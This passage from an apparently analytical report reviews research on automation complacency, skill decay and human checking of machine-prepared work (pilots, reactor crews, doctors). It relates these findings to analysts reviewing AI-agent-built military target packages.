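Students in a laboratory have a few hours' training and little at stake, so experienced people might monitor better. In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of twenty airline pilots as each flew a one-hour scenario in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight parameters such as speed and altitude much more than at the indicators that show what the automation is doing. They often failed to check that the mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they saw the indicator but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

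That last failure resembles the students' loss of understanding in the route-choice experiment. However, all the pilots flew with the automation, so the study can't show that they would have known more without it. For the first and second predictions, it shows only that experience does not protect people from such lapses. Like the mode indicator, a target package's log of which sources the agent used and dropped is available, but a reviewer has to remember to read it.

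In 2015, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied a simpler monitoring duty, airline pilots keeping watch during routine flight. The pilots' monitoring did not get worse over time, although it usually does in laboratory studies of vigilance. But other tasks kept interrupting them, and they missed things afterwards. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered. They tended to let this happen when it would do no visible harm, but if no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things then too.

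This supports part of the second prediction. It also suggests that shorter shifts alone would not stop reviewers from missing errors, because the pilots' misses came from interruptions and daydreaming and did not increase with time on watch.

### Licensed reactor crews

The most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from nuclear control rooms. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology used data from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme that tests operators in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the workings of a whole plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported on licensed crews who used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual.

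Eight crews of three each tested the plant's pressure relief system for about half an hour, and one relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve that blocks the same line. Then a separate disturbance brought the relief system into use, and later the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. Every crew completed four versions of this scenario, one at each degree of automation, with a different faulty valve each time.

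Awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The crews' workload and their handling of the fault did not change measurably. These results appear to contradict the first, second and fourth predictions.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already presented this experiment alongside three others. In one, automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by for system failures. The researchers searched the records and found 17 probable cases of a crew being out of the loop. After process experts examined these, they concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

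Another experiment, in a French simulator, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. It is weak evidence about crews because most participants were engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system. However, a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.

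In the fourth study they tried to reproduce an expert panel's rating of how automated six realistic scenarios were. They counted automatic actions, timed them and subtracted manual interventions, but could get almost any ranking depending on the formula. They took this as a sign that the degree of automation may not be a real property of complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning gave an aviation example: several airlines dropped rigid automation levels because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that fit no single scale.

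A target package could pose the same problem, because an agent might do all the searching, half the analysis and none of the weapon choice for one target, and a different mix for the next. The fourth prediction would then be hard to test outside a laboratory, even if it is true.

### The dispute over the reactor study

Four researchers, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues praised the attempt to test experts in a realistic setting but made five objections.

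Their most important objection was that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. The lumberjack effect concerns people whose automation breaks down or misleads them, but in the simulator a valve stuck while the procedure system worked as designed. An aid that helps with faults and keeps working might well improve how people handle them, so finding no harm would be unsurprising.

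In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, which limited what their models could explain. They used three aviation safety events to show what the narrow definition leaves out, and proposed separating three kinds of failure. In an elementary failure, the automation itself stops working or has a fault. A systemic failure arises in the wider set of sensors, data and functions that the automation depends on, so the software can run correctly on false input. The third kind is a breakdown in the interaction between the user and the automation, such as an operating mode that the user cannot see.

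On this point Jamieson and Skraaning have the better argument, at least for targeting. If an agent retrieves a listing for the warehouse that went out of date in spring, the package is wrong even though the software worked. Endsley, who sided with Wickens on the other four objections, also accepted that a stuck valve represents many real failures. But the reactor crews had a warning that a reviewer would lack. By Jamieson and Skraaning's own account, the stuck valve left the procedure system unable to carry out its next step, and a crew can see from a halted procedure that something is wrong. An agent with an outdated listing would finish the package without halting.

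The second objection was to the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important process parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, a reviewer can know that the age of imagery matters without knowing that a particular image is eleven months old. Endsley added that people questioned after a scenario may have worked out what happened by then.

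Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no awareness measure has been fully validated for process control, that freezing the simulator would have disturbed the crews, and that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall an isolated event. They also noted that the meta-analysis had included indirect measures. These are fair points about method, but the measure did not test whether operators knew what state the plant was in, so the rise in awareness is weak evidence against the first prediction.

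The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop trouble and worse cooperation with the procedure system as automation increased, and these effects were strong. Wickens and colleagues thought this had been given too little weight by Jamieson and Skraaning, who replied that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. Shayne Loft, an Australian psychologist who commented on the dispute in 2024, argued that experts manage their workload by changing how they work and often know when they are near their limit. If so, the crews may have sensed a real difficulty and worked around it, which performance scores would not show.

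The fourth objection was sample size. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. That is a large effect, and the comparison could easily miss a smaller one. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), which added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the power of this second analysis at 0.94, but power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, so the analysis rules out only effects at least that large.

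Finally, the lumberjack effect is a claim about a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails, and the study did not measure routine performance. The categories were also unclear. In their 2018 table, the two researchers had listed what appears to be the same experiment's null result under routine performance and left the column for failures empty.

The exchange continued in a 2024 journal issue with fifteen commentaries. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke urged researchers to study how whole systems of several people and machines respond to failures. Endsley argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few small studies that don't find it cannot refute it. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the model makes universal predictions and that its defenders should demonstrate them in realistic settings.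 If the effect is only probabilistic, its defenders still need to show how large it is among experts, which nobody has yet measured well.

Wickens was still presenting the lumberjack effect to a NASA audience in October 2021, in a talk called *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. But in their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues had described the evidence that the effect carries over to complex simulations as "ambiguous". That description is reasonable, because the reactor study does not show that experts are immune, and the meta-analysis included too few experts to show that they are vulnerable.

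### Experts, long exposure and partial failures

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, only four of the 18 pooled experiments used participants other than students. The table gives the correlations for those four, using the meta-analysis's coding, and adds the reactor crews as Jamieson and Skraaning coded them in 2018.

| Participants | Routine performance | After a complete breakdown | Awareness |
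| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military personnel without expertise in the task | −0.82 | No figure | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario | 0 | No figure | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | No figure | No figure |
| Licensed reactor crews | 0 | No figure | +1 |

A zero here means the researchers found no significant difference, which is a weak finding when samples are small. Endsley noted that the first study had six participants and the second had three in each condition. The twenty controllers used an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse than by hand, though not significantly (p = 0.14), even though the unreliable condition always came last, when they had had the most practice. So the one result on professionals after a breakdown leans slightly towards the lumberjack effect.

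For experts, the pilots' missed mode changes and interrupted watches give the second prediction some support, but the first and fourth remain open. Targeting analysts might differ from all these groups. A reactor crew trains for years on one plant and has instruments that show its state directly, while an analyst reviews a new building in every package.

No experiment in this group followed people for weeks. The volunteers with the steady engine monitor began to miss failures within half an hour, but it is unclear whether months of use would make people worse or teach them where to look. Loft described evidence for both. People often miss an automated system's first failure and then do better on later ones. Most experiments stage several failures in a session, while real systems fail more rarely, so the experiments may make people look more alert than they would be at work. On the other hand,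 experimenters usually scatter failures at random, so participants can learn only how often they occur. In aviation and defence, Loft had seen operators learn the circumstances in which their automation becomes unreliable and step in at the right moments.

Researchers have paid the least attention to partial failures. Kanaan and Donmez, who study driving, sorted 93 failure events from studies of automated vehicles into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories. Only two studies had used a systemic failure, in which the automation does what its designers intended but the result is still wrong. In the fifteen commentaries, no one defended the usual staged failures as representative of real ones.

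An outdated listing in an otherwise sound package is a failure of this neglected kind. Analysts could perhaps learn when to expect one, as Loft's operators did, if they noticed that the agent handles refineries well and repair shops badly. To notice this, they would have to find out which approved packages were wrong.

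## Studies of skill loss when practice stops

Researchers have to test people twice, weeks or months apart, to find out whether reviewers lose the skill to do the work unaided. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes skill loss as especially common in the military, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real, and among operators of automated systems, who rarely need their manual skills. An analyst who reviews an AI agent's packages in peacetime would be in both positions.

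### How researchers measure forgetting

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes some early psychologists who experimented on themselves. One practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another took a typing test 25 years after learning, and again after 50 years. They could not type as well as before, but they relearned faster than they had first learned.

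Researchers now usually train people to a set standard, test them, leave a gap without practice and test them again. They divide the average change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people, so they can combine results from tests that use different units. An average scorer in a newly trained group who lost one standard deviation would then score better than only about 16 percent of that original group.

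In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, participants kept an estimated 76 percent of their gain in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors. The estimate for errors is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 25 to 92 percent.

Both measures can mislead. Each attempt is also practice, so an average over several attempts may hide how badly the first one went. People also trade speed against accuracy, so an analyst who takes twice as long but makes no more errors than before may have lost skill or become more careful.

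### Why thinking tends to fade faster than handling

Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay in 1998, pooling 189 results from 53 articles. According to Tatel, they found almost no loss within a day and a loss of more than one standard deviation after a year. Accuracy fell by 1.02 standard deviations on average and speed by 0.33. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite the meta-analysis for the finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

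Arthur and colleagues thought accuracy suffered more because learners often reach their best accuracy early in training and mistake it for mastery. The difference between cognitive and physical skills probably has more to do with repetition. A pilot makes thousands of small corrections with the controls, until the movements need little thought. The pilot may work out a fuel requirement only once per flight, and has to recall each step.

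In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations.

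The newest meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports, the same number as Tatel's dissertation, and gives the same monthly rates of loss. When people did not use a skill, they lost half of what they had gained from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. However, Tatel found no significant difference between the monthly rates of loss, which were 0.08 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. The 1998 contrast between accuracy and speed is therefore less certain.

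Both newer analyses include only skills with a physical component, so they can't show how fast an analyst loses the ability to weigh two conflicting reports. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis with physical skills only, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with about 1 in the original. Tasks without a physical component may have caused much of the early loss in the original, although the two analyses also drew on different sets of studies.

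Time without practice explained only about 14 percent of the variation in results between studies of accuracy. Accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from job-relevant training, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between loss and time without practice.

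Results from medicine vary just as widely. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that one study found a complete loss of simulated shoulder-surgery skills after six months, while anaesthetists in another kept 80 percent of their emergency airway skills. This literature does not provide a forgetting curve that could be used to schedule training for a targeting cell.

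### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots resemble package reviewers more closely than people who stop work altogether do, because pilots stay on the job while a machine does part of it. Casner and colleagues tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours, removing different kinds of automation in turn.

The pilots' handling skills held up well, although only two of the sixteen said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. Without either aid, the sixteen pilots left their assigned course on only 1 of 48 occasions during the arrival, compared with none under full automation. They missed assigned altitudes on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 under full automation, but this difference was not statistically significant.

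The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacon, which none of them had practised recently. Almost all could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one pilot finished without an error.

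The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults, then introduced faults. When an altimeter gave false readings, all sixteen pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling indications in their regular training did no better than the rest. A reviewer could similarly notice that the picture of the warehouse is eleven months old but not look for a newer one.

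It is less clear that these pilots had lost a skill. Casner and colleagues tested them only once and had no earlier scores to compare. About every two minutes, they also asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). The researchers suggested that these pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating, and so let their skills fade. But a pilot who daydreams during the test may make the same errors with their skills intact. That would be a loss of situation awareness, and more navigation practice might not prevent it.

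Other studies compared pilots who had practised recently with pilots who had not. Matt Ebbatson and colleagues reported in 2010 that pilots' manual handling was related to their recent flying experience. Slides from the RETRE Conference (2009) describe what appears to be the same research, with 66 airline pilots. The method separated each pilot's slow control corrections from rapid ones by analysing their frequency, and it could distinguish a student from an instructor. Bainbridge had expected a similar difference between plant operators who were in practice and those who were out of practice.

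In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared two extreme groups of pilots from one airline, nearly all chosen at random. The 27 long-haul captains had about 15,000 flight hours each but averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month. The 30 short-haul first officers had about 3,400 hours each and averaged 16.6 landings. On a hand-flown approach, seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits used in licence tests. The captains were also twenty years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice may not fully explain the difference.

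*Flying the Needles* (2016) partly addresses this problem. It covers 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, made up of captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and recent practice predicted it better than total experience or time since flight school. These results make age and rank less likely explanations, although the two fleets may have flown different aircraft. The subtitle names automation as the cause, but long-haul pilots also make fewer flights, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying less often.

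Puentes's study of incident reports, *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, gives some contrary evidence. It found no significant difference between pilots of traditional and highly automated aircraft. But pilots choose whether to file these reports, so the study is a weaker test than putting pilots in a simulator.

Pilots may also misjudge their own skill. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test in which thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline licence. If analysts are no better at judging themselves, reviewers' own opinions would be weak evidence of whether they can still build a package.

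### Flight planning and plant start-up

Flight planning is the aviation task closest to desk analysis. Volz began the thesis *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018; article version with Michael Dorneich, 2020) by interviewing pilots, who considered calculation and estimation the hardest skills for novices. Estimation mattered because a pilot with a rough figure in mind can tell when a computer's answer looks wrong.

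Volz then taught 59 students to calculate headings, flight times and fuel use with a hand-held manual flight computer. The students returned every two weeks for five sessions, and 46 completed all five. One group always worked by hand. Another worked by hand in the first and last sessions, but in the middle three used a tablet that did the calculations. A third alternated between the two methods.

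| Group | Correct by hand, first session | Correct by hand, last session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always by hand | 73% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% |
| Tablet in the middle sessions | 78% | 37% |

The tablet group's scores fell about twice as much as those of the group that always worked by hand (p = 0.045). Its members also took about ten minutes for the last session instead of seven, and found it more demanding. However, the three groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

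More surprisingly, the score of the group that always worked by hand fell from 73 to 53 percent within two weeks and never recovered, although its members kept practising. Volz suggested this was because nobody told the students whether their answers were right. Analysts who build packages also get poor feedback, so their practice may preserve less skill than their hours of work would lead one to expect.

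The students were beginners who had learned a method in one session, so the results may overstate how much skill an experienced analyst would lose. They had to produce answers by hand, but the study didn't test whether they could spot a wrong answer on the tablet, which is the skill pilots said they relied on. A reviewer might forget how to calculate a casualty estimate and still recognise an implausible one.

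Research on simulated process control also distinguishes skill from knowledge. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 people to run a simulated plant and compared three kinds of refresher: practising the task again, taking a test and rehearsing the steps mentally. In two related experiments on starting up a plant, with 68 people each, Kluge and Frank measured retention of skill and knowledge separately. Similarly, a reviewer may have become poor at weighing sources while still being able to recite the rules for it in an exam.

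### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The closest evidence on experts at work comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

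This is close to what a targeting cell would want to know, because the doctors were searching real images for something easy to miss. But the study was observational, and Gan and Gan note that it cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions. If doctors tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The study also measured how often doctors found adenomas, with no independent count of those they missed.

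Even a real decline among the doctors could have two causes. They might have become worse at recognising an adenoma, or got used to waiting for the machine to mark one and searched less thoroughly. Lost recognition skill would need retraining, but a warning might correct the careless searching within a day. Gan and Gan propose a study that could separate lost skill from the other explanations. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order, and researchers would record each team's practice and test the teams repeatedly without the tool.

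### People who never learn the skill

All these studies assume that people already had the skill. Recruits who start as reviewers have no earlier score from which to measure a decline, so a test of skill decay would not detect any deficit. It would be more useful to compare recruits who learn by building packages with those who learn by reviewing them.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran an experiment in 2026 on people learning to use an unfamiliar code library. According to Gan and Gan, it showed that AI assistance can affect how much people learn and that the outcome varied with how they used it. The experiment covered the first stage of learning and did not measure how quickly experts forget. For targeting, it suggests that two recruits with the same AI agent could learn different amounts, depending perhaps on whether they ask it to explain a conflict between records or just to resolve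 it.

Other studies suggest that recruits will be worse off than experts who are out of practice. The early typists relearned quickly because they had once been good, an advantage that someone who never learned does not have. The pilots Volz interviewed thought beginners should do the calculations by hand before using automated aids, so that they develop a sense of when a number is wrong. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on handling skills depends on thorough early training and might not hold if airlines cut that training back.

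### Why a better checker can leave a weaker organisation

In the studies described so far, skill faded because people stopped practising. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ask how much practice an organisation would choose to keep. In their model, reviewers look for a particular kind of error with help from an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. In targeting, the checker could be software that flags old pictures and conflicting records.

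The model uses sensitivity in the sense of signal detection theory: how far apart sound and flawed cases appear to whoever is judging them. Independent sources of evidence add up in the square of that number:

sensitivity² = 0.25 + human skill + checker

The 0.25 is what people could detect without special training. False alarms stay at 5 percent. The organisation pays for training and practice, bears the full cost of missed errors and chooses the cheapest combination. The table shows simulated results after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

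| Checker's contribution | Skill the organisation keeps | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Under the formula, the organisation with the best checker has little reason to maintain its skill. Matching the first organisation's skill of 5.12 would raise its detection rate only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent while the checker worked, a small gain for years of training. The first organisation has a strong reason to keep training, because cutting its skill to 0.48 would lower its detection rate from 86.8 to about 53 percent. Although training less is sensible for the organisation with the best checker while the checker works, it catches only 21.5 percent of errors when the checkers fail.

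The decision can still be right on average. Over the long run, including interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, and the organisation with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. The first does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3 percent and the second misses 23.0 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the organisation can stop work while the checker is down. A targeting cell could often delay a strike on a repair shop, but perhaps not one on a launcher about to fire.

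An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, its detection rate at the start of a failure falls from 50 to 23 percent when it bears 30 percent of the harm. This matters for targeting because the people in the bakery would suffer most of the harm from a mistaken strike on the warehouse.

The numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of how any real organisation behaves. The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. If an agent displays conflicts that only a trained analyst can interpret, a better agent could make the analyst's skill more valuable. The model covers only failures that people recognise, such as a checker going offline, and not a checker that silently passes an outdated listing. Gan and Gan's result concerns only skill, not situation awareness or deference to the machine.

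They also calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve. Suppose a cell needs a skill level of 1 at all times and loses a tenth of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If the agent fails today, the existing staff have to cover today's decisions and those of the next three periods. A cell that starts at 1 falls below the requirement in those three periods, to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To be at 1 in the last period, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. The reserve can be smaller if trained people are already due to arrive or if working without the agent keeps skills up.

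### Which targeting skills resemble those tested

None of these studies tested targeting analysts, but several tested people on comparable tasks. Some parts of a package resemble those tasks more closely than others.

| Targeting task | Closest skill tested | What the evidence suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring an aimpoint on a picture | Physical procedures in the 2025 meta-analysis | Gradual loss over months, slower with occasional use |
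| Finding a covered launcher in a hazy picture | Finding adenomas | Unaided detection may fall even among working experts |
| Judging whether a casualty estimate is plausible | Flight-planning calculations | Using the tool does little to preserve the manual method |
| Following up two conflicting records | Diagnosing a faulty instrument | People may notice a problem and still not cross-check |
| Thinking of another explanation for vehicles in the yard | None | Unknown |

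Reviewing may keep some of these skills in use. A reviewer who opens the pictures and reads the intercepted messages still practises part of the analyst's job, while one who reads only the agent's summary is closer to Volz's students with the tablet. Cells that use the same software could therefore lose skill at different rates.

Short postings make the problem harder to see. Military staff often change posts every two or three years, and in Gan and Gan's model a departure counts as lost skill. As an invented example, suppose postings last two years, so that an eighth of the cell leaves each quarter, and those who remain forget 5 percent of their skill each quarter. If training takes four quarters to have an effect, the required starting stock of skill is about 1.17 with forgetting alone and about 1.74 with forgetting and departures together.

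Replacements reduce that figure if they already know how to build packages, but they may only know how to review them if the schools and cells they come from also use agents. A trial in a new cell's first year would mostly measure skills that its reviewers learned before the agent arrived. With two-year postings, the last of those reviewers would leave within two years.

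## Experiments on judging plans and drafts prepared by a machine

In some experiments, a machine prepared a flight plan, a choice of target, a reply to a patient or an answer to a question, and a person had to judge it. These experiments are closer to a package reviewer's job than the studies of monitoring are.

### Seeing an answer first and not gathering the evidence

When an agent assembles the package on the warehouse, the analyst reads "launcher repair" before forming any view of what the building is. The analyst also hasn't searched the databases, and so hasn't come across the old record that lists grain storage. Either change could make the analyst's judgment worse, and one can happen without the other. An analyst who hears a colleague's conclusion and then repeats the whole search has seen an answer first but has still gathered the evidence. If the analyst is instead handed a stack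 of reports and pictures with no conclusion attached, they have neither gathered the evidence nor been given an answer.

Hiding the agent's conclusion until the reviewer has written down their own could reduce the effect of seeing an answer first, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know that the informant's report exists. An experimenter would need four groups to measure the effect of seeing an answer first separately from the effect of not knowing about the report.

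| | The person gathers the evidence | The machine supplies the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No conclusion shown first** | Builds the package alone | Receives the sources and draws a conclusion |
| **Conclusion shown first** | Reads the machine's conclusion, then searches | Reviews a finished package |

None of the experiments described here had all four groups. Some compared two of them, and others tested only people reviewing a finished product.

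### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked thirty airline pilots to reroute aircraft around bad weather in four cases. All the pilots could open the same maps of storms, winds and turbulence. They used three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots on each:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
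- **Suggestions on request.** The pilot could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The pilot had both of these tools, and a suggested route was on the screen from the start. The instructions said that pilots could accept it or develop their own.

The researchers chose the third case because the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. The software treated the weather forecast as certain and routed the aircraft east between two large Texas thunderstorms that might merge. One of the ten pilots who only sketched chose this route, compared with three of the ten who could request suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically.

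These numbers are the experiment's best-known result, but they are weak evidence by themselves. A difference between one in ten and four in ten could easily arise by chance (p = 0.30 on Fisher's exact test). With groups this small, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least seven pilots in the automatic group had chosen the poor route.

Nine of the ten pilots given the automatic suggestion looked beyond it and worked out routes on both sides of the storms. Only five of the sketching pilots and three of those with suggestions on request did so. Several pilots in the automatic group drew a western route but rejected it solely because they saw moderate turbulence near its end. They then returned to the computer's route without considering that the forecast might be wrong. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better.

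In the first case, pilots who got suggestions from the computer explored less. A storm blocked the way, and all thirty pilots went north of it. Four of the sketching pilots had also worked out a southern route in detail, but none of the other twenty had. Nine pilots in each group with suggestions took the computer's route, which turned back close behind the storm. Only two of the sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther north.

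Layton and colleagues traced this difference to one waypoint. Pilots who were sketching a route had to zoom in there to choose the next leg, and they could see on the enlarged map how close the shorter leg came to the storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. An analyst who has to place an aimpoint on the warehouse roof is in a similar position to the sketching pilots, because the task requires looking closely at a place that happens to contain relevant detail.

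The researchers thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for what they saw, because a designer could not learn from it which step of the work had made pilots think about uncertainty. They admitted making the same mistake themselves. They knew suggestions might stop pilots from questioning a forecast, but hadn't realised this would affect the first case.

The three groups opened much the same weather displays, so a lack of information doesn't explain why pilots with suggestions judged routes differently. The remaining explanations are that they saw an answer first or that they didn't have to construct a route, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. In the third case, pilots who had to request a suggestion did about as badly as those who received one without asking, but some requested it after only a brief look at the weather.

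Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, whose job is closer to a targeting analyst's because they plan routes from a desk. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported on the pilots and dispatchers together. Smith et al. concluded that an early suggestion influences how people assess the situation as well as how they compare options, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision. If that holds for targeting, a package that recommends striking the warehouse could change what the reviewer thinks is happening in the yard.

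### Recommendations in simulated targeting

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment on targeting in 2007. Eighteen participants did a simulated sensor-to-shooter task, deciding which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Sometimes they worked by hand, and at other times an aid organised the relevant information or gave recommendations in one of three formats. The aid was sometimes wrong, and the researchers varied how often.

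When the aid was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. When a mostly reliable aid was wrong, their accuracy fell more if the aid had made a recommendation than if it had only organised information. With a less reliable aid, both kinds of support reduced accuracy when they were wrong.

This experiment is evidence for the fourth prediction, that harm grows as machines move from gathering information to recommending targets. The failures were wrong answers from an aid that kept working, unlike the complete breakdowns in the meta-analysis. The experiment also comes close to isolating the effect of seeing an answer first, because the machine supplied the information in both conditions and added a recommendation in only one. But the participants made quick choices in a simple simulation, where they had no reports to reopen and could not request an image.

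Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in 2004 that people tend not to look for contradictory information once they have accepted a computer's solution, and that short deadlines make this worse. Her examples included redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Cummings and Sylvain Bruni later designed interfaces for matching Tomahawks to missions that divided the work differently between the planner and a search algorithm. A follow-up experiment added time limits to test whether hurried planners would rely more on the automated tools. The planners in these studies took the targets as given, so the results are better evidence of how a reviewer might treat a recommended weapon than of whether the reviewer would question what a targeted warehouse is used for.

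### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

Biro and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which professionals checked language-model text containing known errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

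Between 13 and 15 of the twenty physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. That is a miss rate of 65 to 75 percent among people qualified to write the replies themselves. This gives some support to the second prediction, that reviewers will miss errors in a package.

It is harder to say why the physicians missed the errors. All of them had drafts, so they can't be compared with physicians writing replies from scratch, some of whom would also have made mistakes. A physician might have lacked a fact from the patient's record, deferred to the draft, or hurried because the simulation put no patient at risk. Counting how often physicians "corrected" sound drafts would help identify those who deferred, as in the signal detection example. More than one draft in five in this test contained an error. If errors are much rarer in a real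 inbox, physicians may expect them less and catch a smaller share.

Good writing may also hide errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals evaluated ten replies written by AI and ten by doctors. The AI replies scored higher for readability and empathy but did not differ significantly in accuracy. A reader who treats fluent prose as a sign of care would therefore trust the AI replies more than their accuracy justified. An analyst could make the same mistake with a clearly written target package.

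Physicians behave differently in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use. This is evidence against the idea that professionals approve whatever a machine gives them. But a clinician can ignore the draft and write a short reply in a minute or two, while an analyst who ignores a package may face days of work. Edits also don't show that the clinician checked the draft, because someone can shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing a wrong dose.

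Correcting a machine's drafts can also use up the time the drafts save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians at a large rural health system. If a targeting cell bases its staffing on how quickly people approve sound packages, reviewers will be short of time when a package needs substantial correction.

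### Checking what an agent has done

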